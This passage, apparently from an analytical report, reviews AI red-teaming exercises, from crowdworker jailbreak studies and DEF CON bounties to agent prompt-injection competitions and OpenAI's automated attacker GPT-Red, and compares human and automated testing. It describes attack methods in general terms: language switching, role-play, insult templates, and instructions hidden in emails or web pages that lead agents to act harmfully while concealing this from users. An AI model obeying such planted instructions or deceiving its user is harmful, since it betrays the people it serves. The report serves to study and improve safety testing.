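About 50 workers carried out roughly 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks. They averaged more than 600 conversations each, compared with fewer than 30 for the other workers. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so they don't show that the 50 were skilled attackers.

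Pay probably explains some of this. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, whatever happened in them, and could take on more sets. A worker with 600 conversations would have earned about $1,000, and working faster would have raised her hourly rate. Some workers kept reusing a template that asked for an insulting word for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and changed the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues considered this low-quality data and blamed the incentive to finish more tasks. Experts they consulted had advised paying for time instead of quotas. Anthropic did this for the people who reviewed the attacks, but not for most of the attackers.

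The 35 percent success rate depends heavily on who was judging, because the reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack on the scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

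The dataset of almost 39,000 attacks also had surprising gaps. No worker asked for a harmful program, although the models' training data included some computer code. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they wanted to encourage creativity and admit that they didn't know how to balance guidance with creativity. In a few informal tests, Anthropic's own staff, who knew the system, got bad answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character. The researchers report that the dataset, which came from hundreds of paid workers, contained no successful attacks of this type.

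The record contains little information about the workers. Anthropic collected the attacks anonymously, so nobody can link a worker's background to what she found. Some workers asked the model for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers.

### Arguing over what counts as a flaw

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON attracted far fewer people than the 2023 one, but its organizers set a harder task. They wanted participants to find systematic faults, not just one-off jailbreaks. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports over two days, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

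To win money, a participant had to show that OLMo didn't behave as its model card described. A model card is a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. OLMo's card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer didn't contradict that, because the card allowed for some failures. The organizers deliberately gave little guidance beyond a rubric that required a flaw to be important, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the documentation.

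Most participants at the hacking conference tried to get past the model's safeguards, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked. The adjudicators sent most reports back. During the first day they introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so at the end of the day the adjudicators made jailbreaks ineligible for that award.

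The original standard frustrated one security engineer. He benefited from the $50 awards, then was frustrated again when they no longer covered his jailbreaks. After several discussions with the adjudicators, he began to demonstrate more general failures and left with $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the small awards, but that he needed the stricter rule to go further. This is plausible, but the evidence is one participant's experience, reported by the people who set the rules.

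A researcher at CSET who won the prize for best single submission wrote a separate account. On the first day, the researcher got past the safeguards by switching between languages, added some statistics as the adjudicators advised, and earned a bounty. On the second day, the organizers required submissions in English because the adjudicators had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This rule closed off a type of attack that had just worked. McGregor and colleagues describe the changes to the bounties but not the language rule.

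The CSET researcher didn't understand the new standard at first and asked an organizer about it. That conversation convinced the researcher that the target was the model card more than the model. The card didn't rule out legal advice, so the researcher asked OLMo to summarize laws that didn't exist, and OLMo did so. An adjudicator liked the report but wanted 20 prompts instead of eight, so the researcher added 12 about other invented documents.

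Those 12 prompts closely resemble the pharmacy tester's thirty questions about different medicines, but DEF CON paid for the set as one flaw, so the repetition served as evidence that the failure was general. Organizers then added a warning to users about professional advice to the model card, but this did not fix the model.

McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this in-person help. Relying on such help also makes the exercise hard to repeat, because another organizer could copy the rubric but not the conversations that taught participants what it meant.

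Even the organizers misunderstood part of the target. OLMo came with WildGuard, a separate model for filtering harmful requests and answers. The organizers expected a stricter setup, but found while processing the reports that WildGuard had only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Some findings were therefore faults in how the event had connected the two models, and a company that connected them differently might not have those faults.

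The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

### Thirty high scorers and an unpublished report

In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a more selective approach in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized the red teaming. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled in an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to produce as many violations as possible in three scenarios: harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and TV guide.

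NIST (2024) kept a dated revision history in its evaluation plan. A similar history would have been useful at DEF CON. The June entry describes a specific change, but most of the August entry mentions only updates throughout the document that increased clarity, so readers can't tell from that part how the rules changed.

Humane Intelligence then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, in Arlington, Virginia. Two teams attacked products that four companies had submitted, looking for faults in six risk categories from NIST's AI 600-1 framework. They also had to assess whether the categories were useful for red teaming.

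WIRED first reported the results in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes WIRED's article, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, a finding that DEF CON's English-only rule would have excluded.

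The testers also reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. With a vague category, two testers can file the same answer under different headings, or each can assume the other will file it. This complaint may be more useful today than many of the 139 findings, because the companies have had two years to change their products, while another red team could use the same framework and have the same problem.

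NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so only unnamed sources support the motive, but a participant confirms in a blog post (*unofficial publication*) that the report was not published, and adds that the testers had written it themselves.

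Company representatives attended the exercise and could presumably learn from it, but everyone else has only the total of 139 findings. It isn't clear how many of these were variations on one fault, how they were divided among the four products, or how many attempts failed. The size of the team is also uncertain, since The Decoder reports about 40 people but Kennedy and colleagues say that organizers selected testers from the top 30.

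The same participant, who has a PhD in the humanities, described the CAMLIS exercise in an earlier post, *Red Teaming 2*. The testers worked together on all four targets, and the participant thought "rhetorical expertise" had helped break them. In *Red Teaming*, written during the online contest, the participant noted that it was easy to get a model to reveal its "secret identity." This wasn't a goal in any of the three scenarios, so it presumably earned no points.

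### Almost two million attempts

Competitions with cash prizes produce far larger records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, whose names the organizers hid. In 44 scenarios, they tried to make an agent break its own rules, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records. The organizers offered $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a target.

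Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average attack success rate of 12.7 percent, but that rate is measured per user session, and one session could presumably contain several attempts.

An automated judge gave the first verdict, and experts from the institute could review difficult appeals. Appeals are a sensible safeguard for participants, but they mostly correct cases where a good attack scored zero, because testers have no reason to appeal when they get credit for a bad one.

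The organizers caution that adding OpenAI's o3 late in the contest may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had practiced for weeks and collected attacks that worked on other models, whereas they were beginners when they first attacked the models included from the start.

The main account doesn't break down successes by person, and the average of 31 each would be misleading if a few people had hundreds and most had none. A follow-up competition better shows how uneven contributions can be. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes attacks by 464 people on 13 models over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and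 kept the user from noticing.

Participants could test an attack and read the answer before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict, and this record counts attempts and submissions separately. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which is a success rate of 3.2 percent of attempts or 12.8 percent of submissions. The record also includes the roughly 204,000 attempts that nobody submitted, which most exercises would have lost.

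The researchers say a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One person supplied every attack in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the next three groups, and nine people contributed to the last. Without four of the 464 participants, the competition might not have produced most of its widely reusable attacks, although someone else could have found them later.

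Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, without leveling off. Many may have exploited the same faults, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates and counted an old template with one word changed as a new attack. For several models, successes rose faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a method that others could reuse.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests as a better guide to real attackers than fixed tests. Its summary gives the number of participants but not how unevenly they contributed. This matters to anyone planning a similar test, because a group of 400 recruits might make a system look much safer if it lacked the four most effective attackers.

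### Testers who had heard the insults before

The KAIST exercise on prejudice against graduates of universities outside Seoul was much smaller. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had experienced this prejudice and paid them about $38 each. After 20 minutes of training, each participant had 45 minutes to try to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about their own group. They could use six kinds of prompt template, which the researchers illustrated with examples about unrelated topics to avoid steering them too much.

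The 20 testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. The success rate is 63 percent with the ambiguous attempts included and 76 percent without them. Attempts in this study were whole conversations, averaging almost seven turns and sometimes reaching 26, so neither rate is comparable with the 3 percent in the agent competitions.

Most testers struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. They reused prompts that had worked, changing the characters or the setting. One tester used role-play in five of eight attacks, casting the model as a job interviewer in one and a blind date in another. A tester who worked as a private tutor based an attack on what older students had said about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. Another tester ignored the templates and looked up jailbreaks in academic papers.

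Some testers used their own discomfort as a guide, pressing further when an answer brought back the feeling of a real slight. This helps explain how testers can recognize a weak answer, which those in other studies found hard to put into words. One participant said he thought of the follow-up questions only because he understood the situation from personal experience.

Kim and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to attempt the same task, so they can't show that insiders found more. They found that testers who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49), but the testers judged their own attacks. More sensitive testers might be better at provoking biased answers, or they might call more answers biased. An independent panel from the same group as the testers could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

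The success rates for different strategies also need careful interpretation. Asking the model to make its language more aggressive worked in all nine attempts, but testers would normally try this after the model had begun to cooperate, so the perfect score may reflect when they used it. Role-play worked in 26 of 37 attempts, and its lower rate may be partly because beginners used it before they had gained experience.

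Participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support for five who reacted strongly. They had also screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma. This was responsible, but the record may therefore lack the experiences of people whom the prejudice had hurt most.

### What prizes, deadlines and tips did to the search

| Exercise | What earned a reward | Time | Help for testers |
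|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Completing conversations | Workers could take more sets | Sample topics |
| DEF CON, 2024 | Accepted reports, at $50 or $500, plus bonuses | Two days | Personal advice from adjudicators |
| ARIA and CAMLIS, 2024 | A high score, which could bring an invitation to CAMLIS | Weeks online, then a short event | Teamwork at CAMLIS |
| Agent competition, 2025 | Total successes, speed and first successes | About a month | Real-time feedback |
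| KAIST, 2026 | Taking part, at a flat fee | 45 minutes | Training and prompt templates |

Payment had its clearest effect at DEF CON. Participants produced many single jailbreaks while each earned $50, and at least one moved on to more general faults after the payments stopped. This is almost a natural experiment, because the same people attacked the same model a day later, but they had also had a day of practice and coaching, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the new rule.

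The KAIST testers reused successful prompts even though they earned the same whatever they found, so money isn't the only reason people repeat themselves. With 45 minutes to work, it is sensible to stick with something that succeeds. An organizer who wants variety may have to ask for it directly, for example by telling testers to change strategy after two successes of the same kind.

Short sessions also stop people while they are still learning. Fourteen of the 20 KAIST testers wanted more time, and four thought they had enough. At DEF CON, the model's slow responses discouraged the CSET researcher from developing more prompts until an adjudicator asked for them. The Anthropic workers had plenty of time, but some spent it on a template. Extra time seems to help most when testers have a reason to look for something new.

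Tips are harder to judge because they can improve individual testers' results while making the group's results less varied. The KAIST testers said they would have preferred examples about their own topic, or prompts that had worked for other participants. McGregor and colleagues recommend a public list of successful reports, which would show newcomers what a good one looks like. Such a list would probably raise the number of acceptable reports, but it would also draw people toward faults that others had already found. That would make it unreliable to estimate how many faults remain from the overlap between testers' findings. An organizer could preserve some variety and still give testers some help by letting everyone work alone on the first day and sharing the examples on the second.

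### Skill, persistence or selection

A few people can dominate a record just by trying more often. If every Anthropic crowd worker had succeeded 35 percent of the time, the 50 busiest would still have produced about 80 percent of the successes. To detect skill, an analyst has to compare results per attempt on targets of similar difficulty.

Ganguli and colleagues did something close to this, estimating each worker's effectiveness with a statistical model that controlled for the type and size of the AI model, the harmfulness of the worker's plan and the platform that supplied the worker. Some workers were clearly more effective than others. This is the best evidence of skill in any of the five cases, but persistence could explain part of the difference. The researchers scored each conversation by its most harmful reply, as rated by another AI model, which favors workers who kept conversations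 going.

Selection also makes these records harder to interpret. Workers who enjoyed attacking models, or found it easy, had more reason to take another set of conversations, so skill may have led to persistence. At CAMLIS, the organizers selected people by score, which rewards luck as well as skill. Suppose all 457 people in the online contest had been equally skilled, and each had made 30 attempts, with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt. The average score would be three, but about 33 people would score six or more by chance. An organizer who invited the top 30 would wrongly conclude that they were twice as good as the rest.

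Real participants surely differed in ability, and the CAMLIS testers seem to have been capable, judging by the 139 findings. But no group of average scorers attacked the same products, so nobody knows how much the selection helped. Inviting 15 of the top scorers and 15 people at random would have provided a comparison at no extra cost.

The four people behind the reusable attacks in the agent competition wrote templates that anyone could copy and adapt by changing a few words, so the templates themselves were not tacit knowledge. Any tacit skill was in coming up with them, and one discovery per person is too little evidence to distinguish skill from luck.

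Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model included in the competition. The company could use these rounds to check whether the same people lead when the scenarios change, counting only each person's first 100 attempts so that persistence doesn't decide the result. It could then give the leaders' written advice to newcomers. If the newcomers did nearly as well, a future organizer could recruit widely and hand out the advice. If they fell well short, the organizer would need to bring back the same few people and should report how much of the result depended on them.

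## Fixed test sets compared with testers who adapt

In a prize competition, people can read a system's answer before deciding what to try next, which a fixed test set doesn't allow. Since 2024, several research groups have compared fixed tests, people and software on the same systems. Testers who adapt usually find more faults, though they often have more attempts, time or skill.

### Why a fixed list loses value

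A fixed list is a sample of failures that somebody already knows about. Suppose the pharmacy chain turns its 12 accepted findings into a list and gives it to the chatbot's supplier. The supplier trains the chatbot on those 12 questions, and next month the chatbot answers all of them safely. The chain knows that the chatbot can handle those questions, but it has learned almost nothing about the faults that nobody had found. An adaptive tester would notice the improvement and try something else.

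*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading fixed tests can be. It examined 12 published defenses, such as filters and extra training, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For one specially trained model, the attack success rate was 2 percent on a fixed benchmark and 96 percent under an automated search that revised its attacks after each result.

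A fixed test can also exaggerate an improvement. When Nasr and colleagues added a defense called MELON to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate of a fixed attack fell from 30 percent to zero, but the rate for the automated search fell only from 100 to 89 percent. A developer who saw only the first result would think the problem was solved. The defense did help a little, since the search typically needed 20 tries to succeed instead of 13.

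### People against software in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, people still had a large lead over automated methods. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated methods with experienced testers at Scale AI, a company that does commercial red teaming. The task was to get versions of a small Llama 3 model with added defenses to answer 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. On the three defenses tested against both people and automated methods, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six methods combined.

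However, people could hold a conversation, while the software could send only one message. About 92 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so much of the gap may come from the longer conversations. The human testing could have taken up to 360 hours per defense. Li and colleagues say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing, and they warn against treating their results as proof that people are better.

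The gap was smaller in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who ran a contest for more than 500 people with a first prize of $8,000. They compared the contestants with their automated search on 29 scenarios in which an AI agent read planted instructions. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded. The search, with up to 800 tries per scenario, succeeded in 69 percent, and a fixed attack succeeded in none.

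This comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of the automated search, and Nasr and colleagues note that the results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, people succeeded in about nine scenarios where the search failed, so a developer who relied on that run alone would have missed real faults.

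In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of an online platform with 30 challenges, such as getting a protected model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for users who did everything by hand. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the platform, which has a commercial interest in automated testing.

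The researchers had to infer from the logs who had used a script. They began by labeling sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so their definition of automation partly measures persistence. They report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and eight per manual session. The first figure can't apply to all 868 sessions they labeled automated, which would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves at most about 72 per automated session, still nine times the manual average. Since only 2 percent of attempts on the platform succeeded, retries could explain much of automation's lead.

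Users also chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been better at the challenges anyway. Mulla and colleagues also point out that nobody automates a challenge that takes two minutes by hand.

### Testing agents in 2026

The software in those comparisons was simple by current standards. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing agent that OpenAI trained by having it attack a range of models while those models learned to resist. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. The researchers then had the agent attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the agent succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

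The 13 percent figure for humans is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios in which people as a group beat GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average attack success rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that, in the original competition, people beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 35 percent of scenarios, the smallest share for any model. People as a group must therefore have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 35 percent of its scenarios, unless OpenAI's copy of the competition left many of them out. If OpenAI had pooled the human results, as Nasr and colleagues did, the agent would probably still have been ahead, but by less.

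The agent had other advantages. It had trained against OpenAI's past models, whereas the competitors didn't know which model they were attacking. Its tools could also supply feedback from automated judges and the probabilities the target assigned to its words. GPT-5.5, which didn't have the special training, roughly matched the human average with a single attack per scenario and no access to the target. This suggests that the average human attack was fairly easy to match.

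OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack a working product, an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, sell a newly ordered item at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI now uses testing agents to train its models as well as to test them. Wallace and colleagues write that earlier versions of GPT-Red have helped train every production model since GPT-5.2, although the announcement says since GPT-5.3. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, then improved its safeguards against them. The company says it will continue human and third-party testing, but neither account of GPT-Red gives the share of testing or findings that comes from people. People still write the agents' instructions, and the wording affects the results.

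Other developers use several methods. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. Reflection, which makes Beam, used Gray Swan's automated attacker and public competition, as well as a three-week bug bounty, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Government institutes such as CAISI have also backed human contests.

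It is hard to find a clear case in which a testing agent found something people had missed. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack that worked at least 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. But people in the late 2025 competition used attacks fitting the same description more than 13,000 times, and Dziemian and colleagues ranked this strategy the most successful of 27. People and GPT-Red may have found it independently.

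People probably still find more in some areas. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may discover classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, and that it has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. Scale AI's testers did very well in long conversations. A developer could compare people and an agent directly by giving both the same model for a week and publishing which faults each found.

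### Whether adapting explains the difference

In each of these comparisons, the side that did better had more than the ability to adapt.

| Comparison | Who did better | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People | Several turns per conversation, and up to three experienced testers per request |
| Nasr and colleagues | People, as a group | Hundreds of contestants against one run of the software |
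| Mulla and colleagues | Users with scripts | Many more attempts, and probably more technical skill |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-Red | Long training, more feedback, and a comparison with average human attacks |

A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues does much more to isolate the effect of adapting. They gave the same attacking model the same number of tries at the same target, either as independent tries or with the result of each try shown before the next. The model succeeded more often when it could see the results, and the difference was largest when it had many tries. Extra attempts, skill or pay can't explain this difference, so adapting does help, at least for software that receives detailed feedback.

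Adapting can also narrow a search. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracked testing agents over repeated rounds of attacks. In the early rounds, attacks most like a previous success worked about 13 percentage points more often than those most like a failure. The agents also produced 1.28 to 1.57 times as many attacks resembling successes as chance would predict. Following up successes therefore raises the finding rate but may do little for coverage, as with the KAIST participants who kept reusing prompts that had worked. Wallace and colleagues found that an agent trained against only one model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and that training against many models made its attacks more varied.

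Improvisation also depends on what the tester knows. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked their testers to recover dangerous biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it. After 240 hours of work, the testers had succeeded more often than the automated methods, but less often than against any of the defenses in the main study.

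None of these four studies isolates the effect of letting human testers adapt. An organizer could do this fairly cheaply by having 40 testers send 20 messages each, with equal time and pay. Half would write all their messages before seeing any answers, and the others would read each answer before writing the next message. Any large difference in the number of distinct findings would then come from being able to react.

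### What fixed tests do better

Human testing is a poor way to compare systems, because people don't attack each one equally hard. In one scenario of the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8 percent of the attacks submitted against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defense, and 43.7 percent succeeded with a defense called Spotlighting. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because some had practiced on one before trying the other, rather than because the defense made the model that much weaker.

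A fixed set of attacks gives every system the same test, even if the system didn't exist when people wrote the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran them on the original 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models. Getting this comparison from human testers would have required another contest. The comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, because the set includes attacks that had already worked on it.

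The choice of attacks also affects the test's difficulty. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. If an organizer builds a list from the failures of weak models, strong models will pass it easily, so it will do little to distinguish them.

Fixed tests are also the natural way to check that an old fault hasn't returned. When OpenAI reran human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, none worked, although an automated judge wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red, attacking the same model in scenarios from the competition, succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which partly explains the low rate. A testing agent, like a fixed list, can lose its value once a model has been trained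 on its attacks.

OpenAI also kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and whole types of task, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks on these held-out tests, a lower rate than against the live agent. The tasks differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a difficult fixed set can still reveal weaknesses if the developer hasn't trained on it.

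Fixed sets also make coverage easier to state. A reader can look through a list of 240 requests and see that it contains nothing about children's medicines. In an open contest, the organizer may offer 29 scenarios, but most people will attempt only some, so the report should give the number of attempts at each.

### Using both

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work on its own models, treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline and adds attacks that adapt to each defense. Organizers can also turn the results of adaptive testing into new fixed tests. For *AutoRedClaw* (2026), researchers had a testing agent generate attacks, then made a selection of them into a fixed benchmark for seven agent systems running on four leading models.

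People can supply new attacks too. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which players try to get a password out of a protected model. A player must enter the correct password to reach the next level, so no human or model has to judge whether an attack succeeded. This check works well for secrets but wouldn't work for medical advice, where someone has to decide whether an answer is dangerous.

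A fixed test set stays useful for longer if it is kept private. Gray Swan published the software for its benchmark but withheld most of the attacks, and it offers to run the full set for others on request. The 95 attacks it published had all worked on an open model and on none of the closed ones. However, Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks on their own models so that they can improve the models. A model trained on those attacks will probably do better on the benchmark even if it is no safer in general, so Gray Swan also needs the new scenarios it plans to introduce each quarter.

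The pharmacy chain could do something similar on a small scale. Each month it could run its list first, to compare the result with last month's, and then give its testers a few hours to explore. It should report the two rates separately and add any new faults to the list. For each new fault, the chain could send the supplier one wording of the question and keep another for itself. If the chatbot then answers the first wording safely but fails on the second, the supplier has taught it an answer without fixing the fault.

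## Experiments that vary the instructions

If the pharmacy chain's testers find more faults this month than last, the chatbot may have got worse, or someone may have rewritten the testers' instructions. After reviewing 228 exercises, Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by having an AI model attack other models under 45 different sets of instructions. Comparable experiments with people are scarce, so the evidence on human testers comes from less controlled studies of red teaming and from experiments on ordinary software.

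### Forty-five versions of five texts

Feffer and colleagues started with the five sets of instructions reprinted in their review, from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the competition involving the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, revise each set to name a harm to a person's autonomy, body or mind, and leave most of the rest unchanged. It did this at three levels of detail for each harm, which produced nine versions of each set and 45 in total. For the body, the vaguest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added an example, instructions for making a particular poison.

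The same model then wrote 100 attacks under each set. The attacks failed when sent unchanged, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each scored answer. They ran 22,500 attacks against five open models, three from the Mistral family and two from the GLM family. Some models failed to respond properly, which left 20,812 usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

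| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Kind of harm only, 18.3%; narrower category, 16.1%; one named example, 17.3% | Researchers assigned it |
| Length | Short, 18.0%; medium, 14.9%; long, 19.2% | Researchers measured it afterwards |
| Examples | With, 21.7%; without, 14.4% | Came with the original text |
| Definitions of harm | With, 15.1%; without, 18.7% | Came with the original text |

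The specificity result is the most trustworthy, although the differences are small. Every text appeared at all three levels of specificity, so differences between levels can't come from one organization writing better instructions than another.

The comparisons of examples and definitions are much weaker, because the researchers didn't add or remove either. The overall success rate was about 17 percent, which implies that two of the five original texts had examples and two had definitions (presumably Meta's and the UK competition's, which list types of bad behavior). The seven-point advantage for examples is therefore a gap between two organizations' instructions and those of the other three. Those texts also differ in tone, rules and purpose, which Feffer and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

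### When being specific helps

As instructions became more specific, success rates changed in opposite directions for different types of harm, which the average does not show. For harm to autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2 percent under the vaguest instructions to 15.3 percent under the most specific. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent, then rose to 22.7 percent when the instructions named an example.

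Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a harm narrows the search, which backfires if developers have guarded heavily against that harm or if too few ways to attack remain. They point to GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five targets, where success on physical harm fell from 13.9 to 5.3 percent. But success had already fallen to 5.1 percent when the instructions mentioned loss of life without naming the poison. The model's safeguards seem to have reacted to the general subject at least as much as to the specific request.

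A lower success rate doesn't make the specific instructions worse. An attacker told to cause "physical harm" can choose something mild, whereas one told to get instructions for a poison can't. A developer may learn more from a 5 percent success rate on the poison than from 14 percent on physical harm in general. The experiment measured success rates, not the number of distinct faults, so it can't show which instructions would reveal the most faults to fix.

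### How much the wording matters

To separate the effects, Feffer and colleagues used a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the effects of interest while allowing for differences between groups. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, theirs has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + specificity + length + examples + definitions + target + harm + text

The four terms after the baseline are average effects of the instructions. The last three adjust for differences in how easy each target is to break, how easy each kind of harm is to provoke, and how well each of the five texts works for reasons the other terms don't cover. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 17 percent means odds of about one to five.

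A typical difference between targets multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, which would raise a 17 percent success rate to about 21 percent. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplies the odds by 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20 percent. Feffer and colleagues conclude that choosing which harm to ask about matters nearly as much as choosing which model to test.

That conclusion depends on which models they tested. Their five targets came from only two model families, and including a much harder target to break would have made the choice of model matter more. Three kinds of harm and five targets are also very few groups from which to estimate a typical difference. By a standard measure, the four properties of the instructions account for about 6 percent of the variation in results, and adding the target, harm and text raises this to only 10 percent, so whether a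 particular attack works depends mostly on other factors.

Length had the strongest statistical effect in the model, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The model counts more than 20,000 responses as independent, although they came from 45 texts, with about 15 in each length group. A few unusually effective texts could shift a whole group's result. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw rates, but short ones did better after the model's adjustments. Medium-length instructions did worst in both. Feffer and colleagues think that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, long ones supply material for an attack, and medium ones restrict the attacker without helping enough. This is a reasonable guess, but I would not tell an organizer to shorten or lengthen a 160-word text because of it.

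### An attacker with its own safety training

A definition of hate speech tells a human tester what to look for, but a language model may also recognize the content it describes as something it has learned to avoid. The researchers turned off GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning because the model refused to write attacks when it could reason first. It may still have written milder attacks when the instructions spelled out the harm, which would help explain why definitions were associated with lower success. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that definitions trigger refusals.

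They repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model. It wrote another 22,500 attacks, which succeeded more often than GLM-4.7-Flash's, and as a target it resisted attacks more often than the open models did. The main patterns held in both roles, so they probably aren't specific to one small model. But a frontier model has safety training too, so the repeat doesn't rule out refusals as a cause.

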